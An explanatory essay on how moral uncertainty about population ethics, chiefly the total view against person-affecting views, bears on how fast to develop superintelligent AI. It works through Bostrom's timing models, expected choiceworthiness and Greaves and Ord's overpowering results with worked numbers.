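# How astronomical future value can outweigh people alive today in decisions about the pace of AI

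## The choice between faster and slower AI when unsure whose lives count

A pace decision is a choice between developing or deploying advanced AI sooner and doing so later. Governments make one when they regulate AI companies, and the companies make one when they schedule the training of a stronger system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 62 million a year. He thinks that AI far beyond human ability could cure diseases and reverse aging if it does what its makers intend, so a large share of the people who die during each year of delay might otherwise have been saved. But developers in a hurry have less time to learn how to control what they build, and an uncontrolled system that powerful might kill everyone and end humanity's future. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic,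 writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still calls for slower progress, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Concern for people alive today does not always favor faster AI, because extinction would kill them all. Bostrom's models, which count only existing people, tend to favor accepting quite high risks, though often after a short wait. The deeper disagreement is about whether it counts as a loss if people who do not exist yet never get to live. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so the answer matters a great deal for how fast to develop AI.

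### Whose lives count

A population axiology ranks outcomes from better to worse, including outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, ever live. On the total view, or totalism, an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. Totalists usually set zero well-being at the point where a life becomes worth living, as Hilary Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field. Any extra person above that point makes the world better. Extinction would prevent every good life that would have followed, so a small cut in the chance of extinction can outweigh a great many deaths today.

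Many people resist the idea that creating a happy person does good. On a person-affecting view, bringing happy people into existence does not in itself make things better. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, quote Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan for this idea: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". To turn the slogan into a ranking, one has to say who counts. Presentists count only people who exist, or have existed, at the time of the decision. Necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever the decision-maker chooses. A child who will be born next year whatever is chosen therefore counts for necessitarians but not for presentists.

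The difference between presentists and necessitarians probably shrinks when the decision is about the pace of AI. A change as large as the arrival of advanced AI would alter who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few decades hardly anyone born on the faster path would also be born on the slower one. Both views therefore count roughly the same people, those alive today.

Greaves sees serious problems with both positions. Against presentism, she imagines two futures with the same number of people, none of them born yet, who live in bliss in one future and in hell in the other. A presentist has to rank the two as equally good, which she calls absurd. Her case against necessitarianism involves three options, like those of a woman who can have a child who will flourish, have the same child in circumstances that leave the child badly off and herself slightly better off, or remain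 childless. Because she could remain childless, the child's well-being doesn't count under necessitarianism, so having the child badly off ranks above having the child flourish. If she could not remain childless, the ranking would reverse.

The total view has its own unwelcome implication, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: however well off a population is, some much larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. No theory of value can avoid all such problems, because a series of impossibility theorems identifies several sets of conditions that can't all be met together, though each condition is hard to give up. Greaves and Ord conclude that an honest inquirer has to be uncertain.

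### Choosing without settling the ethics

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a government considering a carbon tax. Even if its members knew exactly how much the tax would cost people alive now and how much it would help people later, they wouldn't know what to do if they didn't know how to weigh the later people against the present ones. Similarly, forecasters might one day settle how many deaths a year's delay in AI would cause and how far it would lower the risk of extinction, and a conscientious official could still not know whether to delay.

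The official's credence in a moral view is her degree of belief in it, between 0 and 1, and her credences across the rival views add up to 1. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given view. Numbers can represent choiceworthiness when a view ranks the options and also implies how large the gaps between them are compared with one another.

The official could act on the view she finds most credible. MacAskill and colleagues call this rule My Favorite Theory and reject it, partly because its advice depends on how one counts theories. Say she has credence 0.4 in the total view and 0.6 in person-affecting ethics, which is therefore her favorite. Then she learns that presentism and necessitarianism are distinct person-affecting views and splits the 0.6 evenly between them. Her favorite is now the total view, at 0.4 against 0.3 and 0.3, although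 her credence in it has not changed. The rule also ignores how much is at stake. It would have her choose an act that is slightly better than its alternative on a view with credence 0.51 but gravely wrong on a view with credence 0.49, which looks reckless.

Their own default rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each view by the credence in that view, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest sum. For an option $A$ and views $T_1, \dots, T_n$:

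$$EC(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} C(T_i) \times CW_i(A)$$

Here $C(T_i)$ is the credence in view $T_i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of $A$ on that view.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to give much of the money away. The winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which a gift to a very effective malaria charity has choiceworthiness 1,000 and a gift to the winner's own family has 10. The winner has credence 0.6 in a family-first view, on which the values are 40 for the charity and 60 for the family. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, far above the family's 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, even though the winner thinks the family-first view is more likely to be right.

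Most of the support for the rule comes from an analogy with ordinary risk. In Greaves and Ord's example, a cyclist who puts the chance of theft on any given day below 5 percent still locks the bike, because losing it would be much worse than having to lock it. MacAskill and colleagues use a bet on arithmetic to answer the objection that moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, so it makes no sense to speak of a 10 percent chance that the total view is true. The thousandth decimal digit of pi could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7. The bettor's credence reflects ignorance of the digit, and ignorance about ethics seems no different in this respect.

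### When the less credible view decides

The official has credence 0.9 in a person-affecting view and only 0.1 in the total view. This example assumes that faster AI is better for existing people and that slower AI makes extinction less likely. The table uses small, invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Person-affecting view (credence 0.9) | Total view (credence 0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
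|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI | 5 | 0 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 |
| Slower AI | 0 | 100 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

Slower AI comes out ahead, although the official is 90 percent confident in a view on which faster AI is better. The zeros themselves don't affect this result, because adding 1,000 to both entries under the total view would raise the expected choiceworthiness of both options by 100 and leave the difference between them unchanged. What matters within each view is its stakes, the difference in choiceworthiness between the two options. The stakes are 5 on the person-affecting view and 100 on the total view, and this twentyfold difference outweighs the ninefold difference in credence.

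People often use unequal stakes to argue about AI without any formula. Katja Grace, for example, writes that the stakes of overregulating AI are "minuscule" beside those of underregulating it (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). A reader could accept that for the sake of living people alone, if the danger to them is great enough. The official in the table is in a more awkward position, because she thinks delay is worse for living people, and they are the only people who count on the view she mostly believes.

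Swamping happens when one view decides a choice because of its stakes, even though credence in it is low. Greaves and Ord call it overpowering. At a credence of 10 percent, some people will see nothing wrong with this, and the official may just look prudent. But if the stakes on the total view rise from 100 to 1 million, a modest figure if the future might hold many times more people than the present, that view decides even at a credence of one in 100,000, since 0.00001 × 1,000,000 is 10 and the other side still comes to only about 5. The official would be setting the pace of AI by a view she is almost certain is false. As Makins points out, this is the same sensitivity to stakes that made the rule attractive. To make the formula respond to large stakes in the lottery case but not in the AI case, one has to add something to it or change the numbers that go in.

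Infinite values cause a different problem. If an option is infinitely good on one view and infinitely bad on another, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule gives no answer. If only one view has infinite stakes, any credence in it above zero is enough to determine the choice. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely worse than failing to save lives, so that a person with 1 percent credence in it apparently may not lie even to save several people. Their main reply is that infinite values also break decision theory for ordinary risks, so any solution there should work here too. Swamping can happen with finite stakes, and the value of a future with a vast number of people is still finite. Expected choiceworthiness is then always defined, and the other view prevails if credence in the high-stakes view is low enough. In the table, the total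 view no longer determines the choice once credence in it falls below about 4.8 percent.

The table's weak point is the size of the 5 relative to the 100. If both numbers in the person-affecting column are multiplied by 50, faster AI is still better on that view and the ratios between differences in value within it are unchanged, so in that sense the column describes the same view. But faster AI now has an expected choiceworthiness of 225 against 10, which reverses the verdict. Ruling this out requires an intertheoretic comparison, a statement of how a difference in value on one moral view compares in size with a difference on another. There may be a good one. Totalists and presentists seem to agree on the value of lengthening the life of someone already alive. If that agreement fixes a common unit, the larger number under the total view stands for more lives, and the official has much the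 same reason to heed it as the cyclist has to use the lock. But the unit may be only a convention. In that case, slower AI wins only because of how someone chose to combine the two views, and another choice, equally faithful to both, would have favored faster AI. Greaves and Ord show that the total view prevails at any credence above zero once the possible future population is large enough, but they admit some sympathy with readers who would rather give up the method than accept this result.

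## What a delay is worth to existing people and to the total view

The official's stakes of 5 for existing people and 100 on the total view were arbitrary. To replace them, she has to estimate how many years of life a delay costs people now alive, how many it saves them by making extinction less likely, and how much value beyond their own lives extinction would destroy. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the total view and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. His 2026 paper counts only existing people and is much more favorable to speed.

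### Launching now or never

The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faces that risk year after year can expect to live about 1/0.0007 more years, which he rounds to 1,400. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy as long as

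$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

and this holds for any $x$ below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit comes almost entirely from the ratio of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch to 40 years without one. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the limit would drop to 33 percent. The limit also assumes that the alternative is never launching, but people deciding the pace of AI can choose to launch later. Bostrom compares a launch to heart surgery, and a patient who would choose a dangerous operation over none may still do better to wait for a more skillful surgeon. When a reader took the model to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that it shows only that life expectancy goes up, and that it leaves out many other important factors.

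### How long to wait

His next model lets the launch happen at any time $t$, in years from now. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate $m_0$ of 1 in 40 a year. After a successful launch the rate falls to $m_1$, 1 in 1,400. The probability that the launch kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and shrinks by the same fraction $g$ every year as safety research advances, so at time $t$ it is $p_0 e^{-rt}$, with $r = -\ln(1-g)$. A person's expected remaining years of life are then

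$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The left-hand term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The right-hand term multiplies her chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch time:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

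If this comes out negative, existing people do best with an immediate launch.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If it shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait for existing people is 9.4 years. If it shrinks by 99 percent a year, one year is enough, because hardly any risk remains by then. If it shrinks by only 1 percent a year, launching at once is best for them, since they would die faster than the risk falls. Long waits make sense only when the risk shrinks at a rate between these extremes, or when the starting risk is extreme.

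Bostrom then changes what a year of life is worth. For each of four starting risks, the table gives the best length of delay if the risk shrinks by a tenth each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
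| Life after the launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting later years favors a longer wait because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now and an expected 40 are worth about 18, so the expected life after launch falls from 35 times the life at risk to less than twice as much. In the now-or-never comparison, discounting alone lowers the highest tolerable risk from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Doubling the quality of life after the launch favors a shorter wait, since people who discount the future also want the better life to start soon.

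Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them on the spot, so Bostrom accounts for risk aversion. He uses a standard utility function from economics in which each additional year adds less value than the one before, and takes its curvature from studies in health economics. Applied to plain years, the function makes a life 35 times as long about 14 times as valuable. This lengthens the waits somewhat, but the risks at launch are still large. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait in the bottom row is 8.4 years, and the launch then has a one in five chance of killing everyone.

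The advice to pause briefly comes from a more detailed model in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study the dangerous system directly. In one scenario the system is five years away and the risk shrinks by 5 percent a year until then. When the system is ready, the risk shrinks at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, and then slowly again. The best pause after the system is ready lasts about nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent.

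A decision-maker who could also skip the five years of preparation should do so in both cases, because the same amount of time adds more safety later. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could shift the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### A death rate that is too high

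Appendix A of the paper assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which makes short delays look more harmful than they are. That rate gives an average of 40 remaining years, but it puts far too many of the deaths early on. Among 8.1 billion people, it would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, while the actual number is about 62 million, or 1 in 131. Real death rates rise with age, so a 30-year-old will very probably survive this year and is much more likely to die in her seventies, but the model gives her the same yearly risk of death at 30 as at 75.

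The model therefore overstates the number of people who would die during a short delay by a factor of about 3.3. With a death rate of 1 in 131 in the formula for $t^*$, and a starting risk of 20 percent that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait goes from 8 months to 11 years. The risk below which existing people should launch immediately drops from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. Eleven years is a little too long, because the people alive today get older while they wait and their death rate rises. If it had reached 0.9 percent by then, which is a guess, the best wait would be a bit under ten years.

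The correction matters less when the model also includes discounting and a doubled quality of life. In that version, using the actual death rate changes the best choice at a 20 percent starting risk from an immediate launch to a wait of about 2.4 years. The finding that existing people should not wait for many decades therefore mostly holds, at least for moderate starting risks, but launching at once is best in far fewer cases than in the paper's tables.

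Existing people also have conflicting interests, which an average obscures. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have little time to wait, and that people whose lives are miserable have less to lose, so both groups should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off in policy favors speed.

### What a count of life-years leaves out

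In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's paper for counting only people alive today and for looking almost entirely at their well-being instead of what they want. He says that ordinary people, if asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, will not answer 95 percent, or 20, or even 1. He also wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack, because whenever someone objects that the advice is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

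Bostrom had given much the same answer to readers who raised similar complaints online. He doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where delegates for rival moral views decide together. On consent, he replied that a patient who has the final say about an operation can still use an analysis of the odds. He also granted that people would probably quote the paper out of context.

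The caucus reply seems fair in the official's case. She has to fill in the person-affecting column before she can combine it with anything, and it would be odd to fill it in with the total view's concerns. But the reply doesn't settle what belongs in that column. If existing people badly want humanity to go on, a person-affecting view might have to count that wish.

In a comment under the online version of Bostrom's paper, one reader reran the Appendix A model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that shrinks by a tenth a year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. The calculation keeps the inflated death rate of 1 in 40, so concern for future generations is a reason to wait longer that is separate from correcting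 that rate. Life expectancy changes so slowly around its peak that people can gain a lot of safety by giving up a small share of it.

Bostrom's treatment of family feeling doesn't address this point, because it covers only relatives who are alive now. He argues that love for children and grandchildren is a reason to prefer a later launch, that love for parents and grandparents is a reason to prefer an earlier one, and that the two roughly cancel. He told a critic that the wish that the world not end belongs in a separate analysis, which he had set aside. Another reader doubted that this wish is strong, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most direct way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. The 10 percent sacrifice is an assumption, and nobody in the exchange had evidence for that figure.

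A harsher objection comes from footnote 21, which allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, although the paper mostly treats catastrophe as all or nothing. A reader noticed that, in the now-or-never model, this makes a 97 percent chance that everyone dies exactly as good as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave no one to rebuild.

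Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from letting a technology proceed, even if the expected numbers match. He also noted that the certain killing produces extremely unequal outcomes, which some people object to in itself. Both replies are reasonable explanations of why the certain killing might be worse, but they rely on considerations other than the sum of life-years. They therefore imply that the sum is an incomplete guide to what may be done to existing people. The objection also illustrates what the total view adds, because the two deals are equal for people alive today and differ, in the reader's argument, only in what happens afterward.

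Other critics asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. The paper does test the effect of progress in ordinary medicine. In the scenario with five years of preparation and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 by the time the system is ready. Bostrom adds that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch 50 years from now.

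One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of a breakthrough in life extension without AI, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. Bostrom gave no number in his reply, but said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. He thinks that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he counts this as another reason to make any pause as late as possible. The complaint seems right to me, because the main tables include no figure for non-AI life extension. The short waits in those tables therefore depend on such life extension being unlikely or slow to arrive.

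### The future that extinction would end

The loss from delay is far larger on the total view. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom imagined that humanity's descendants settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, with about $10^{13}$ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, $10^{23}$ people could live there at a time. He estimated that about a hundred trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

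That would be an overwhelming case for speed if speed were the only thing at stake. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of ten million years uses up only 1 percent of one billion years, whereas extinction loses all of it. He therefore concluded that reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same ratio, a one-year delay is worthwhile on the total view if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

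Later he put the point in terms of lives saved. Haggstrom quotes him as claiming in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one part in a hundred million, so the claim requires a future of at least $10^{16}$ lives. That is more than a million times the number of people alive today, but far smaller than the population of a settled supercluster.

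The ten-million-year figure leaves out the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching the system against this background risk. If the danger of launching shrinks by 10 percent a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, humanity maximizes its chance of survival by waiting until the danger falls to about 1 percent. If the danger starts at 20 percent, that takes nearly thirty years. A higher background risk would shorten the wait, and Bostrom expects that risk to increase as other technologies become more powerful.

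The two views apply the same kind of reasoning to very different losses from waiting. If only existing people count, a year's delay means losing nearly 0.8 percent of them. On the total view, it means losing a tiny fraction of an enormous future, plus the chance that the future disappears for some other reason. With the actual death rate and a danger that shrinks by a tenth each year, existing people would want to launch once the danger had fallen to about 6 percent. Under Binder's assumptions, a totalist would wait roughly another seventeen years.

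### The running case

Suppose the official can delay the launch by one year. The world has 8.1 billion people, and 62 million of them will die during that year. A launch today has a 90 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. An extra year of safety research would cut that risk to 9.5 percent. Success would give each person then alive 1,400 more years of life. The numbers in this running case are illustrative, and the official could reasonably dispute any of them.

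| Effect of a one-year delay | Calculation | Life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people who die while waiting | 62 million × 0.9 × 1,400 | $-7.8 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Existing people saved by the lower risk | 8.1 billion × 0.005 × 1,400 | $+5.7 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Net effect on existing people | | $-2.1 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Future people who get to live | $7 \times 10^{15}$ × 0.005 | $+3.5 \times 10^{13}$ |

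The 0.9 is there because the people who die during the delay would have had only a 90 percent chance of a successful launch without it. Existing people lose about 21 billion life-years on balance, or 2.6 years each, so on a person-affecting view the official should not delay.

The margin is thin, however, because extinction kills existing people too. Delay breaks even for them when it lowers the risk by 0.9 × 62 million / 8.1 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. The 1,400 years appear on both sides and cancel, so the threshold is the same whether success gives people 1,400 years or 14,000. If the extra year cuts the risk by more than 0.7 points, delay is better for existing people as well, and both of the official's views favor it. If Amodei is right about how much an extra year or two of safety work could achieve, person-affecting ethics supports his call for slower progress even if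 future generations don't count.

The threshold is sensitive to the death rate. At 1 in 40 it would be about 2.2 points, which is why the inflated rate in Appendix A favors speed so strongly. If ordinary medicine halved the actual death rate, the threshold would also halve. The calculation also leaves out the people who would still die each year after a successful launch, about 6 million at a rate of 1 in 1,400. Counting them lowers the threshold from 0.7 points to about 0.6, but delay is still the worse choice in the running case.

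Cutting a 10 percent risk by half a percentage point reduces it by one twentieth. At the rate used in the earlier examples, one tenth a year, a year's delay would cut the risk by a full percentage point, and existing people would gain from it. But as the risk shrinks, each further year removes less, so even if an official's views on delay agree at first, they will probably conflict later.

For the total view, the table assumes a future of $7 \times 10^{15}$ life-years, which is a modest choice. It amounts to a hundred trillion people living 70 years each, as many lives as *Astronomical Waste* counts as lost for each second of delay. With 10 billion people alive at a time, such a future would last 700,000 years. If the delay raises the probability of this future by half a percentage point, the expected gain is $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ life-years. A totalist also subtracts the 21 billion life-years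 that existing people lose, but the gain to future people is about 1,600 times as large.

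## How the larger stakes come to decide

In the running case, the stakes on the total view are about 1,600 times as large as the stakes for existing people. That ratio depends on a guess about how many people will live if humanity survives. Greaves and Ord work out how larger guesses affect the official's choice if the official maximizes expected choiceworthiness (which they call expected moral value).

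### A benefit now and a chance of extinction

Greaves and Ord's main scenario has two options, Safe and Risky. Safe leaves everyone as well off as they are now, and future generations follow. Risky makes everyone now alive slightly better off, but carries a small probability that the present generation is the last. If humanity survives, the same future people live as under Safe. Greaves and Ord also assume that future people would be better off on average than present people, even if present people receive the benefit from Risky.

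A pace decision has much the same structure, with an early launch as Risky and a delay as Safe. But in the scenario, present people enjoy the benefit whatever happens, because extinction only means that nobody comes after them, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill them. A delay therefore also saves some of them, and in the running case this offsets most of what they lose by waiting. Neither what present people gain from a delay nor what they lose depends on how many people might live later, and this is all the argument requires on the person-affecting side.

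On the total view, waiting also loses some value, and this loss grows with the size of the future. But the gain from a lower risk grows in the same proportion, so the gain remains far larger than the loss, as in *Astronomical Waste*.

### How each view values an outcome

Let $N$ be the number of people who ever live in an outcome and $w$ their average well-being. Greaves and Ord then compare these views:

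| View | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Total | $w \times N$ |
| Average | $w$ |
| Variable value I | $w \times g(N)$ |
| Variable value II | $f(w) \times g(N)$ |
| Presentism | $w_P \times N_P$, counting only past and present people |
| Necessitarianism | $w_Q \times N_Q$, counting only people who exist whichever option is chosen |

The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced the variable-value views as a compromise between the total and average views. The function $g$ rises by less with each extra person and never exceeds a fixed limit. Adding people to a small population therefore matters almost as much as on the total view, while in a very large population almost only the average matters. In the second version, $f$ similarly reduces the weight of further gains in well-being, so raising an already high average counts for less.

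### Why the total view wins in the limit

Suppose 10 billion people are alive, each with a well-being of 50. Risky raises this to 51 and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Future people would have a well-being of 60. The table gives Safe's lead over Risky on each view, so a negative number means Risky is better. It uses version I of the variable-value view, with $g(N) = 10^{11}N/(10^{11}+N)$, which levels off at 100 billion. To keep the arithmetic short, it leaves out people who have already died.

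| Future people | Total | Variable value | Average | Presentism, necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −4 billion | −3.7 billion | −0.455 | −10 billion |
| 100 billion | +50 billion | +22 billion | −0.009 | −10 billion |
| 1 trillion | +590 billion | +49 billion | +0.079 | −10 billion |
| 100 trillion | +60 trillion | +55 billion | +0.090 | −10 billion |

On the total view, every extra future person adds 1 percent of 60, or 0.6, to Safe's lead, so the lead grows without limit. On the person-affecting views, Risky leads by one point for each of 10 billion people, however many others might live later. On the average and variable-value views, Risky is better when the future population is small, and Safe becomes better as it grows. On the average view, this happens only because future people are better off than present ones. If their well-being were only 40, Risky would always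 be better on that view, but never by more than one point. Safe would still become better on the variable-value view in this example, because that view gives some value to a larger population in itself.

To combine the total view with presentism, the official needs an exchange rate between their units. Let $k$ be the number of total-view units that one unit on the presentist scale is worth, and let $q$ be her credence in the total view, with the rest in presentism. If $c$ present people each gain $b$ from Risky, and $n$ future people with well-being $d$ face an extinction risk of $p$, then Safe's lead in expected choiceworthiness is

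$$q\,(p\,n\,d - c\,b) - (1-q)\,k\,c\,b$$

Safe therefore wins when

$$n > \frac{c\,b}{p\,d}\left(1 + \frac{k\,(1-q)}{q}\right)$$

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so a large enough future population always exceeds it. With equal units and 10 percent credence in the total view, Safe wins once there could be about 167 billion future people. At 0.1 percent credence, the threshold rises to 17 trillion. If the official also makes each presentist unit worth a million total-view units, it rises to about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$. At any finite exchange rate, there is still some number of future people above which Safe wins.

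For the larger stakes to determine the decision, the rate has to stay the same as the future grows. Some rules meant to give each view equal influence raise the rate in step with the stakes on the total view. Under those rules, the lead on the total view no longer outgrows the other side.

Greaves and Ord also show that each increase in the future population improves Safe's position, apparently because Safe gains on the total, average and variable-value views in the table and loses nothing on the others. An official who chooses delay on a low estimate of the future's size would therefore choose it on a higher estimate too, as long as her other numbers stay the same.

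The extinction risk doesn't have to be large either. If $p$ is a thousand times smaller, the future has to be a thousand times larger to compensate, but the result in the limit is the same.

### Adding one person, and settling space

In another of their scenarios, the total view prevails even though its stakes stay the same. The choice is whether to add one person with a life worth living but below the average. On the total view, this adds the person's well-being to the value of the world, however many others exist. On the average view it does harm, but the harm shrinks as the existing population grows. Adding someone with a well-being of 40 to a million people at 50 lowers the average by about a hundred-thousandth of a point. On the person-affecting views, adding the person is neither better nor worse, since that person doesn't exist yet and need not exist.

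This is awkward for supporters of variable-value views, whose appeal comes largely from the intuition that adding a below-average person is good when few people exist and bad when many do. An official who splits her credence between the total and average views gets the reverse, because the average view has the most influence when the population is small and the total view dominates when it is large.

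In the last scenario, people on Earth give up some well-being so that their descendants can settle other planets, where life may be worse than on Earth but still worth living. As the number of settlements grows, the gain on the total view grows without limit, while the loss on the other views is bounded, as in the extinction scenario.

### What a rival view would have to hold

A view avoids being overpowered in the extinction scenario only if it favors Risky by a margin that grows without limit as the threatened population grows. Greaves and Ord mention a "Reverse Total View", which gives every outcome the negative of its value on the total view. This view meets the condition, but nobody believes it. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious view meets the condition, apart from some critical-level views, discussed below.

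Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that future stakes can also outweigh present ones on asymmetric views. These views hold that the badness of creating a miserable life is greater than the goodness of creating a happy one. If the share of miserable lives stays the same, a larger future contains more of them, so its disvalue can grow without limit.

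In one of his examples, $10^{21}$ people have happy lives and half as many have lives that are as bad as the happy ones are good. This future is worth $+0.5 \times 10^{24}$ on the total view. It is worth $-0.4 \times 10^{24}$ on an asymmetric view that gives a happy life a tenth of the weight of a miserable one. Doubling the population doubles both numbers, so population size alone is no reason to choose one view over the other.

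The exchange rate between the two views can change which outcome an official should prefer. Rozendal points out that the asymmetric view could mean either that happy lives matter a tenth as much as totalists think, or that miserable lives matter ten times as much. In the first case, an official with equal credence in both views should want this future to exist, since $+0.5 \times 10^{24}$ outweighs $-0.4 \times 10^{24}$. In the second, the asymmetric value becomes $-4 \times 10^{24}$ and she should prefer extinction. So when the stakes grow without limit on both views, different fixed exchange rates can give different results even in the limit.

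Many people who think that creating happy people is neutral also think that creating miserable people is bad, which makes asymmetric views hard to dismiss. Suppose the official's 0.9 credence in person-affecting ethics is credence in a view of this kind, and that a miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good. In a very large future, the interests of existing people hardly affect the sum. If a share $s$ of future lives is miserable, each future life is worth $1 - 2s$ on average on the total view and $-s$ on the asymmetric view. The official's expected value per life is then $0.1(1-2s) - 0.9s$, which is negative if more than one life in eleven is miserable. In that case the rule favors the option with the higher risk of extinction, and a larger future strengthens the case for it. A view that gives happy lives no weight implies that extinction is an improvement whenever the future contains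 any misery. Many would reject the view for that reason, which is why Rozendal concentrates on moderate versions.

### Critical levels

On a critical-level view, adding a person improves the world only if that person's well-being is above some level $\alpha$. The value of an outcome is $(w - \alpha) \times N$, and the total view is the special case in which $\alpha$ is zero. If $\alpha$ is positive, adding huge numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living makes things worse, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But it also has the unwelcome implication that, for any given population of people in torment, a large enough population of people whose lives are worth living but fall below $\alpha$ is worse.

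Because these views all count extra people without diminishing returns, none of them overpowers the rest of the family, and their values combine into one. Greaves and Ord give the example of someone with 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a critical-level view:

$$0.4\,wN + 0.1\,(w-\alpha)N = 0.5\left(w - \frac{\alpha}{5}\right)N$$

This equals the contribution of a single view with a critical level of $\alpha/5$, held with 50 percent credence. So the averaged view is the one that prevails in the limit. The total view prevails only if the official has no credence in any other member of the family.

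If $\alpha$ is 50, the averaged level is 10, and future people at 60 are well above it. But if the official has 10 percent credence in the total view and 40 percent in the critical-level view, the averaged level is 40. A future of people at 30 then counts against survival by 10 points per person, although each has a life worth living. As the number of these people grows, the rule favors Risky by a larger margin and overrides the total view and any other view on which survival is better. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to expect future people to be above the averaged level, in which case the refinement makes little practical difference. An official who expects a large but mediocre future, or who has high credence in a high critical level, can't assume they will be.

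The average view is closer to this family than it looks. In the table's example, Safe becomes better at about 111 billion future people on both the average view and a critical-level view with the level set at 51, the well-being of present people under Risky. As the number of future people increases further, Safe's lead levels off at 0.09 on the average view but keeps growing on the critical-level view.

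Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that even this difference can largely disappear once the average includes the "background population", which is everyone the choice doesn't affect, such as past people and animals. When this population is huge, each new life changes the average so little that adding a second is worth almost exactly as much as adding the first. The average view then ranks options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at the background population's average well-being.

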